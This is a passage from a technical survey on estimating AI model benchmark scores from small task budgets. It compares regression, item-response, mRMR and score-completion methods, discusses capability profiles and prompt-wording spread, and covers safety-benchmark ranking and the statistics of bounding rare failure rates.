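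- Anchor Points groups tasks by past models' answers and runs the task at the centre of each group. The evaluator then either weights the results by group size or puts them into a regression.

The two item-response methods, p-IRT and gp-IRT, come from tinyBenchmarks. These are the estimation errors in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Method | Similar, 50 tasks | Similar, 100 | Similar, 200 | Stronger, 50 tasks | Stronger, 100 | Stronger, 200 |
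|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random tasks | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Regression, best of 10,000 tests | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Corrected estimate | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Joint optimisation | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
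| Lasso | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| Matrix completion | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

When the past models were similar to the new ones, regression on 50 random tasks cut the error from 4.8 points to 2.9, and gp-IRT cut it to 3.3. Searching 10,000 tests for a better one reduced the error by only another 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the score from the results matters much more than choosing the tasks.

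Their own figures contradict their claim that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many tasks. Random sampling with 100 tasks had an error of 3.3 points, while three of the other methods had errors of 3.0 or less with 50. The claim is closer to the truth for larger tests, where only one method with 100 tasks did better than random sampling with 200. Judging by the random-sampling errors in the table, the simple regression with 50 tasks was as accurate as random sampling with about 120 to 140.

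For stronger new models, the regression's error rose to 13.6 points, about three times that of random sampling. gp-IRT had roughly the same error as random sampling, at 4.7 points against 4.6. Only the corrected estimate had a lower average error, at 4.0 points, and it beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 50 tasks, it was as accurate as random sampling with about 66.

### Why more tasks don't rescue the regression

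Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve an error that came from an unlucky draw of tasks. Random sampling's error fell by more than half, from 4.6 points to 2.0. The regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1, so most of it must be bias.

The errors at the three test sizes allow a rough estimate of that bias. The squared error should equal a constant squared bias plus a variance inversely proportional to the number of tasks. Fitting this to the errors at 50 and 200 tasks gives a bias of about 10 points and predicts an error of 12.0 points at 100 tasks, close to the actual 12.1. By this estimate, even a very large test would leave an error of about 10 points.

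The regression's penalty on large weights pulls estimates towards the past models' average, which is too low for a stronger model. The regression also gives no weight to tasks that every past model failed, because they can't help to tell past models apart. Suppose a fifth of the pool consists of such tasks, and a new model solves half of them. Those successes add 10 points to its full-pool score, but the regression doesn't count them, however many of these tasks are in the test.

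The two versions of Anchor Points run the same tasks but compute the score differently, one with a regression and the other with a weighted average. For similar models, the regression had the smaller error with 50 tasks, 3.6 points against 4.9. For stronger models, its error was 13.4 points, against 5.6 for the weighted average. Most of the increase in error for stronger models therefore comes from the learned formula rather than the choice of tasks.

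Item-response models probably do better because they can assign a new model a higher ability than any in the past data. If a new model solves several hard tasks, they predict high scores for it on other hard tasks too. Their estimates are still somewhat biased. With 200 tasks, gp-IRT's error was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for random sampling.

For stronger models, the corrected estimate reduced random sampling's error by 13% with 50 tasks but by only 2% with 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger test covering more of the pool. That explanation would work for estimates of the domain average, but for a fixed pool, the finite-pool correction shrinks both methods' errors by the same factor. Something else must have contributed, perhaps that they fitted the predictor on the tested tasks.

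### Choosing tasks for the regression

The more recent *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It chooses tasks by minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a rule that favors tasks whose results are informative about the full score and overlap little with those of the other test tasks.

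It measures this with mutual information, the amount that one result tells you about another. For two right-or-wrong tasks, the formula is

I = Σ p(a, b) log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

The sum covers the four combinations of right and wrong, and each p is the share of past models with that result. If the results on the two tasks are unrelated, I is 0. If half the past models solve both tasks and the other half solve neither, I is log 2, or 0.69. A similar measure relates each task to the full-pool score.

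The first test task is the one with the most information about the full score. At every later step, the evaluator adds the task with the highest value of

(information about the full score) / (average information about the tasks already chosen)

The best version then fits a quadratic regression, which uses both the results and the products of pairs of results, so solving two particular tasks can count for more or less than the sum of solving each alone.

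Bowyer and colleagues tested this on the seven of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks that come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of results for openly available models. They used 30 past models and 10% of each benchmark's tasks. These are the average errors in percentage points, with benchmarks weighted so that those with widely spread scores don't dominate:

| Method | Similar models | Top 30%, past models from the weakest 70% | Top 30%, past models from the weakest 50% |
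|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, quadratic regression | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random tests, quadratic regression | 1.9 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Random sampling | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Corrected estimate | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

For new models similar to the past ones, mRMR did best by a clear margin. Random sampling would have needed about 27% of the tasks to reach the same error. But when the new models were stronger than all the past ones, mRMR failed in the same way as the other regressions, so the two studies agree. The corrected estimate again had the lowest error for stronger models, although its small lead over random sampling could be due to chance.

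The results also support the view that the prediction method matters more than how tasks are selected. With the same kind of regression, choosing tasks by mRMR lowered the error by only 0.3 points compared with the best of 10,000 random tests.

Extrapolation damaged rankings as well as scores. When the past models were similar to the new ones, mRMR put about 92% of pairs of new models in the right order, compared with 88% for random sampling. When the past models came from the weakest half, mRMR's figure fell to 76%, while random sampling's stayed at 88%. A strong model may solve nearly all of mRMR's test, because the rule tends to choose tasks of medium difficulty for the past models. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using mRMR for models much better or worse than the past ones. They intend it for checking saved versions of a model during training and for experiments on models that aren't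 at the frontier.

The rule also needs data from enough past models to show which tasks are informative. With only 15 past models, gp-IRT had lower errors than the rule. As with an adaptive test, the evaluator can't use the plain average instead if the new model looks unusually strong.

### Stronger, newer or merely different

A new model may come from an unfamiliar family even if it is no stronger than past models. Bowyer and colleagues tested this case by leaving a whole family, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the past results and then estimating its members' scores. On six benchmarks, mRMR's error stayed at 1.5 points and gp-IRT's rose from 1.8 to 2.1, compared with 2.7 for random sampling. Both methods were therefore nearly as accurate on a new family, as long as the past models covered its range of scores.

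An experiment on ImageNet supports this. Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression using only past models with an accuracy below 80%. It still beat random sampling for new models below 80%, but was much less accurate for those above. This may also explain why tinyBenchmarks was as accurate on the most recent models as on randomly selected ones. Many recent models are small or specialised, and need not be stronger than all earlier models.

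Strength isn't the only thing that matters, however. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each new model succeeded and failed on the same tasks as the past models. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

averaged over the past models. Expected agreement is how often two models would match if their successes were unrelated. Two models that each solve 70% of the tasks would match on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. If they actually match on 79%, their similarity is 0.5.

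For nearly every method except random sampling, errors tended to be larger for less similar models. This was true even of the corrected estimate, because poor predictions increase its variance. On ImageNet, the corrected estimate with 50 tasks had a lower average error than random sampling with 100, but random sampling did better for the least similar models. A method with a low average error can therefore still give poor estimates for the models that evaluators know least about.

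### Ranking two models

*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how reliably small tests show which of two models is better. Its minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which a small test puts at least 80% of model pairs in the right order. If it is 5 points, the test can't reliably rank two models 3 points apart.

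Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is a lower standard than statistical significance. If scores are plain averages and chance is the only source of error, 80% of rankings are correct when the gap between the models is about 0.84 standard errors of the difference. An 80% chance of a significant result requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors.

Yauney and colleagues started with results for 470 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Between 409 and 447 of these models had complete enough results to use on each of three benchmarks. A fourth benchmark, MMLU, had results from 366 models. They typically drew 300 past models and 50 new ones at random, and repeated this 50 times.

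With 10 tasks, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Most methods needed much larger gaps. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

Anchor Points did best on these tiny tests, but some of its advantage may come from using more information than random sampling did. It averaged the probability each model gave to the correct answer, while random sampling counted right and wrong answers. Counts often produce ties, which Yauney and colleagues treated as failures. Two closely matched models that differ on a quarter of all tasks will tie on about a quarter of random ten-task tests.

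Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models of the same size (8 billion parameters) on MMLU-Pro. With 25 tasks, every method had a minimum detectable difference of at least 5 points, so none could reliably rank the 51% of pairs within 5 points of each other. Even with 1,000 tasks, most methods couldn't reliably rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other.

The advantage of choosing tasks soon shrinks as the test grows. These are the minimum detectable differences on MMLU-Pro for a broader mix of models, each with a margin of error of about 1 point:

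| Method | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 | 3.7 |

With around 250 tasks, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and the minimum detectable differences were 2 points or less. With 500 tasks from MMLU, random sampling and tinyBenchmarks could both separate models 2 points apart. On MMLU-Pro, random sampling and many of the other methods correctly ranked models that far apart more than 90% of the time.

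Anchor Points, by contrast, was the worst method with 1,000 tasks. At that size, 47% of its groups on MMLU-Pro contained a single task, and the largest 10% of groups held half the pool. Each result from a large group therefore had to represent many different tasks.

Yauney and colleagues also tried spreading the test tasks evenly. They gave each task a position based on past models' confidence in the correct answer, then drew tasks with a sampler that makes similar tasks unlikely to appear together. This design is closer to a formal low-discrepancy design than the text-based methods in the earlier section, but it requires past results. It didn't consistently beat random sampling on small tests; only Anchor Points did. The evenly spread design was also the slowest method, taking 3 to 5 minutes to choose a test on the larger benchmarks, compared with about 4 seconds for random sampling.

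Yauney and colleagues divided the models at random, so these results don't show how the methods would rank models stronger than all the past ones. They also checked whether the small tests predicted rankings on a second set of tasks from the same benchmark. For tests drawn from a whole benchmark, the minimum detectable difference hardly changed on the three larger benchmarks.

### When past results pay for themselves

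Every method in these comparisons except random sampling needs past results, and collecting them can take far more runs than the small tests save. Filling a response table for 100 models and 10,000 tasks takes a million runs. If 50 tasks with a structured method are as good as 150 random ones, the evaluator saves 100 runs per new model and must test 10,000 new models to make up for the initial million.

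Zhang and colleagues' results are slightly less favourable. For similar models, regression saves about 70 to 90 runs per model, so it breaks even after 11,000 to 14,000 new models. For stronger models, the corrected estimate saves only about 16 runs per model, so it breaks even after more than 60,000.

Evaluators who need precise scores can break even much sooner, because they save more runs per model on larger tests. With 30 past models and a pool of 10,000 tasks, filling the response table takes 300,000 runs. If mRMR does as well as in Bowyer and colleagues' test, it needs 1,000 tasks per new model where random sampling needs about 2,700. That saves about 1,700 runs per model, so the evaluator breaks even after about 180 new models. A developer who tests hundreds of saved versions of its models could reach that number, provided the past models cover the same range of scores.

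A smaller response table also lowers the cost. Yauney and colleagues found that using 300 past models instead of 50 helped little, and that adding even a few more test tasks usually helped more.

But the table needs occasional new models to keep up with rising scores. Adding ten models a year to a table of 10,000 tasks takes 100,000 runs. If each test saves 100 runs, the evaluator would have to test 1,000 new models a year to offset those runs.

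The calculation changes completely if the past results are free. Ling and colleagues note in their survey that a response table requires many full evaluations unless public results exist. But public results have many gaps. Every Eval Ever, a community collection of results for individual questions, covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has results for only 15% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, and that 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. The past results also have to come from a comparable set-up, which for an agent includes the software around the model.

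Helm and colleagues propose a method for such patchy data. Most methods can compare two models only on questions that both have answered, but theirs also compares answers to similar questions, using embeddings of the questions and answers. It places models with similar answers close together on a map and fits a regression that predicts a model's score from its position.

The new method was tested on a part of Every Eval Ever that had complete results, with answers removed for the test. With one question from each of 16 sets, the method's average error was 7.0 points, compared with 22.4 for the plain average. With eight questions per set, the errors were 6.0 and 8.1 points. On 18 sets from HELM, another public collection, the plain average was already better with eight questions, with an error of 9.2 points against 10.9. An item-response model did worse than the plain average on both collections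 with eight questions. The theory behind the new method assumes that new and past models come from the same population, so it gives no guarantee for a much stronger model.

Free results may also come from models unlike the one being tested. In Yauney and colleagues' data, the largest model has 141 billion parameters and the highest MMLU-Pro score is only 59%. An evaluator who uses those results to test a new frontier model is likely to face the same conditions under which regression was off by 13.6 points.

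## Can a small budget give a profile of abilities rather than one score?

An overall score doesn't show whether an AI model is better at chemistry than at law. A profile does, but each domain's score is less precise because it is based on only some of the tasks. If 100 random tasks are spread evenly over ten domains and a model solves 70% of the tasks in each, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points for each domain's score and 4.6 for the overall score.

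Errors that large can make a model that is equally able in every domain look much stronger in some than in others. If a model would solve exactly 70% of the tasks in every domain, its best and worst domain scores on such a test will typically differ by 40 to 50 points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 84 tasks per domain, or 840 in all.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling steadies the profile by pulling each domain's score towards the overall average:

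estimate = w × domain score + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the model's true scores across domains, and s is the standard error of one domain's score. With ten tasks per domain and a τ of 5 points, w is 25 / (25 + 210), or 11%.

Suppose a model scores 70% overall but would solve only 55% of legal tasks. Even if the test shows exactly 55% for law, the pooled estimate is 68%. The true weakness is 15 points, three times the usual difference between domains, and less than 2 points of it remain visible. The weight grows with more tasks or with larger differences between domains:

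| Tasks per domain | Standard error | Weight if τ is 5 points | Weight if τ is 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 11% | 52% |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 37% | 84% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 54% | 91% |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 70% | 96% |

Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average. With ten tasks per domain and a τ of 5, the typical error falls from 14.5 points to 4.7 if the evaluator knows the overall average. But reporting that average for every domain would give a typical error of 5.0, so the evaluator could get nearly all of the improvement by reporting one score instead of a profile.

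The evaluator also has to know τ, and can't get it from a short test. The variance of the ten domain scores should be about 235 if τ is 5 and 210 if the domains don't differ, but chance alone shifts that variance by about 100. The evaluator has to estimate τ from past models' results, which can also show which domains tend to rise and fall together.

### Several abilities

An item-response model with two abilities gives the chance of solving a task as

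P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the AI model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the task depends on each, and b sets its difficulty. This relaxes the single-ability assumption and allows predictions for domains that the evaluator hasn't tested. Suppose history questions depend on knowledge, mathematics problems on calculation, and a chemistry task equally on both, with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 1. If the first two domains put a model's abilities at 1.5 and 0.5, its chance of solving the chemistry task is 73%.

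The fitted abilities rarely have such clear meanings. An evaluator could replace knowledge and calculation with their sum and their difference, adjust the a values to match, and get identical predictions for every task. *SkillEval* (2026) therefore criticises models with several abilities as hard to interpret and not uniquely determined. *Beyond Scores* (2026) ties each ability to particular tasks by recording beforehand, as a row of ones and zeros, which abilities each task requires. The profile then depends on those labels being right. Predicted domain scores, by contrast, stay the same however the evaluator defines the abilities.

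A larger problem is that past models may not have varied in the way the new one does. In this made-up table, each past model's coding score is 10 points below its mathematics score, and its law score rises half as fast:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past model A | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Past model B | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Past model C | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| New model D | 70% | predicted 60% | predicted 65% |

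If D's developer trained it heavily on code and it would score 85% there, the prediction is 25 points too low, and running more mathematics tasks won't help. To estimate a score in an untested domain, the evaluator needs results from past models in both the tested and untested domains, including some models with D's kind of imbalance.

### How much do models' profiles vary?

On many benchmarks, models differ mainly in overall strength. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores across 19 models and five benchmarks, and a second factor for 7%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks to one factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also favours a single factor, and warns that separate abilities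 would correlate so strongly that software estimating them might not converge on a solution.

These percentages depend partly on which models are included. A table with both very weak and very strong models makes overall strength look more important than it would among leading models of similar strength. Adding more models doesn't necessarily add variety. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses results from 4,272 models to study 56 MMLU subjects, but most of those models derive from a small set of closely related ones.

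Strong overlap between benchmarks does make it possible to estimate several scores at once from few questions. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 5,000 language models to pick the most informative questions from six benchmarks. It kept fewer than 860 of the 28,632 questions (under 3%). It used the answers to these to estimate each benchmark's score, with a typical error that averaged 1.24 percentage points across benchmarks, and the total score, with a typical error of 0.58 points.

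For a model that scores 70%, a random test of 860 questions split evenly over the six benchmarks would have a standard error of about 3.8 points per benchmark, roughly three times metabench's error. But the six estimated abilities share a common factor whose rank correlation with the total score is 0.94. Much of metabench's accuracy therefore probably comes from estimating a model's overall strength, which wouldn't help with a model that has an unusual profile.

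### Predicting benchmarks nobody ran

Score-table completion works with whole benchmark scores instead of individual answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells had a score. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the rest as follows:

1. Convert each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100%, and put all benchmarks on a common scale.
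2. Give each model two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark two numbers, v₁ and v₂. The prediction for a cell is the overall average, plus an adjustment for the model, plus one for the benchmark, plus u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.
3. Find the values that best fit the known scores, by solving for the models' numbers and the benchmarks' numbers in turn. A penalty on large values pulls unusual profiles towards the average, much as partial pooling does.
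4. Convert the predictions back to percentages.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Predictions of hidden scores were most accurate when each model was described by two numbers, rather than one or more than two. An analysis of the completed table suggests that one of the two main patterns tracks general capability, while the other separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

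They also tested BenchPress on 27 models, using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten, but these medians count every known score as a prediction with zero error. The average model in the table has 31 scores. If ten are known, the median of all 31 errors is the sixth-smallest of the 21 errors on hidden scores. The real predictions must therefore be less accurate than the 2.6-point median implies, and part of the improvement from five known scores to ten comes from adding five more zeros.

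BenchPress made better predictions for a model when the table included other models with similar scores. Error varied about 40-fold between models, and removing a model's closest matches made its predictions worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose profile resembles no other, but a profile would be most useful for that kind of model. Removing all the other benchmarks on the same topic made no significant difference to the predictions, so a predicted mathematics score may depend little on the model's other mathematics results.

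An evaluator can partly tell in advance which predictions are unreliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second program to estimate how reliable each prediction is, based on how much data supports it and how much different prediction methods disagree. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. The evaluator could accept those and run the benchmarks whose predictions are doubtful.

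Simpler methods may predict missing scores as well as low-rank completion does. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicts them using only each benchmark's average and spread and the correlations between benchmarks, and found that low-rank completion was not significantly better. The average correlation in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* was 0.82. At that correlation, a model one standard deviation above average on one benchmark should be about 0.82 standard deviations above average on another, and the uncertainty in that prediction is 57% of the original spread.

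These methods can't produce a detailed profile from 100 tasks, because each known score in the tables usually comes from a full benchmark. MMLU-Pro, one of the five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend running, has 12,032 questions. If an evaluator instead ran 20 random tasks from each of the five, a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 10 points, and the errors in these scores would affect all the predictions.

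### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses incomplete benchmark scores to place models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the underlying method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. The method applies the two-parameter item-response formula to whole benchmarks instead of tasks, so each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to discrimination. A Bayesian fit estimates all three quantities together and gives each model a 90% interval. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

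The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. The two scores are therefore evidence of the same capability, and two models can have comparable index values even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

A single score can't represent a profile of abilities. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. Separate indices for mathematics and software engineering give a partial profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 was lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167.

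If the software scale works like the main one, we can predict Fable 5.1's scores from its three-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. When Astra scores 50% on a benchmark, Fable should score 65% if the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, but only 56% if it has WeirdML's. A three-point gap can also be smaller than the uncertainty. In Epoch AI's data on leading models, for example, the interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138.

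The top of the index has since changed, but a high value still doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that then led the index, on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Scales based on what tasks demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) builds a profile from the demands of each task instead of from correlations between past models. It uses written rubrics to rate how much knowledge and what kinds of thinking a task requires. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the result as a set of public benchmark tasks, each with a demand profile. An evaluator runs a model on these tasks and relates the model's successes and failures to the demand levels. For example, a model might succeed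 on most tasks up to level 3 for logical reasoning but up to level 4 for scientific knowledge.

Rating every task on every scale could let a small test measure more, because each task gives a result for every scale. A hundred tasks would give a hundred results for each scale, while dividing them among ten domains would give only ten for each domain. The gain is smaller if the tasks that require the most knowledge also require the most reasoning, because the evaluator can't tell which demand caused the failures. The evaluator would then have to choose tasks that require a lot of one and little of the other.

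The demand levels don't depend on which AI models existed when the tasks were rated. This avoids one cause of error on stronger models, provided the test includes tasks that challenge them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* also uses the ratings to predict success on new tasks and benchmarks. The approach works only if the rubrics capture what makes tasks hard for AI models, which may differ from what makes them hard for people. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point to an encouraging result for overall scores. A related method called Scales++ chose tasks by their cognitive demands and estimated those scores with an average error of 2.9%, without using any past models' results.

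### Do task properties carry over between languages?

A profile may also have a row for each language, and an evaluator might hope to use task properties fitted in English for all of them. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether this works. They ran about 100 models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and on 400 questions from a translated MMLU in seven. They then fitted item-response models to each language separately and compared the results. These are the average rank correlations between pairs of languages:

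| Task property | MGSM | Translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Difficulty carries over only moderately from one language to another, and discrimination hardly carries over at all. The correlations also vary widely between language pairs: for difficulty on MGSM, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across much of the range. Difficulty was more consistent across languages for questions about science and medicine than for questions about other subjects. Random error in the fits doesn't seem to explain the disagreement between languages, because fits to separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language.

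The most complex item-response model, which has three parameters, was the least reliable for choosing a smaller test. Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of the tasks and used them to rank models left out of the fit. On MGSM, the rank correlation with the full test was 0.97 for the one-parameter model and 0.95 for the three-parameter model. On the translated MMLU, it was 1.00 for the one-parameter model and 0.69 for the three-parameter model. A perfect ranking from about 33 questions is surprisingly good, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, evaluators who have to reuse English results should rely on difficulty rather than discrimination, and check whether translation has changed individual tasks.

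### The spread across prompt wordings

A model's score can also change with the wording of the instructions for each task. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method for estimating the whole spread of scores across many wordings. The median describes typical performance, the 5th percentile describes what an inexperienced user might get, and the 95th describes what an expert at writing prompts might get.

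PromptEval needs no results from past models. It applies the one-parameter formula to a single AI model and treats each wording as a test-taker, so the ability θ measures how well the wording works. The evaluator runs a small, balanced selection of wording–task pairs, fits the formula and predicts the results for the remaining pairs. As in p-IRT, the estimated score for each wording combines the observed answers with the predictions. Sorting these scores gives the percentiles.

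Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates for 100 wordings on MMLU using only as many evaluations as it takes to run the benchmark twice with one wording, or 2% of all wording-task pairs. On a benchmark of 250 tasks, that budget would give each wording only five tasks. At a score of 70%, a plain average of five answers has a standard error of about 20 points, so the differences between wordings' averages would be mostly noise. PromptEval reduces this noise by adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks each wording was given. It can also estimate θ from an embedding of the wording, which lets it use results from similar wordings.

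The formula assumes that a better wording raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. If a wording confuses the model only on mathematics problems, and the evaluator happens to test that wording only on other tasks, PromptEval will overestimate the model's score with that wording.

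## Can a small budget measure safety risks and rare failures?

Safety evaluators may want to rank models by how safely they behave, estimate how often a model will fail in use, or find failures so that developers can fix them. A small test can often rank models well, and a targeted search can find failures quickly, but estimating the rate of a rare failure is much harder.

### Ranking models by safety

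Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks. They marked each response as safe or unsafe, fitted a two-parameter item-response model to past models' marks, and ranked ten other models by their estimated "safety ability". They repeated this with 70 to 100 random divisions of the models. The table shows the smallest adaptive test they tried whose ranking had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full-benchmark ranking, and how a random sample of the same size did:

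| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks run | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 (never reached 0.90) | 0.97 |

On five of the six benchmarks, adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90 with at least 80% fewer tasks than the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories, it needed 99.9% fewer. But 38 random tasks from AIR-Bench, 99.3% fewer than the full benchmark, already gave a correlation of 0.93. On HarmBench, a set of direct requests for harmful help, random sampling did as well as adaptive testing.

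On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, adaptive testing still hadn't reached 0.90 when Spagliardi and colleagues stopped at 3,000 questions, while random sampling reached it with about 556. They had results from only 29 models, so errors in the fitted task properties may have made adaptive testing choose less useful questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive testing worked on WMDP with equally few models.

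A correct ranking gives little information about how often a model does harm, because the ranking would stay the same if every model's rate of unsafe responses tripled. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%. Two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% both look safe, but their unsafe rates are 4.3% and 0.1%. Benchmarks also define "unsafe" differently. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon and counts correct answers as unsafe, so a model can rank as safe because it knows little biology.

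### What a test without failures can rule out

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n random trials contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If 300 random trials produce no failures, the evaluator can put the rate below 1%. Putting it below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 47,000 trials in total to put the rate below 1 in 10,000.

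The trials have to be random draws from the requests the model will get in use. Running one prompt 30,000 times gives a bound for that prompt only. The rule also assumes that whoever judges the responses catches every failure. If the judge misses half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a million requests a day and fails on one in a million will produce one harmful response a day on average. Ruling out a higher rate would take three million trials without a failure. Measuring a rate takes even more trials than bounding it. If the rate is p, getting a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p trials, or a million for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

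### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator builds an unsafe version of the model, samples responses from it, and calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model produces it, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to responses instead of tasks.

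Suppose a model gives a harmful response to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version does so once in ten. If the unsafe version makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely, each harmful response sampled from it gets a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the evaluator expects 50 harmful responses, which gives the correct estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 13% of the rate. Plain sampling would need more than 500,000 responses to be as precise.

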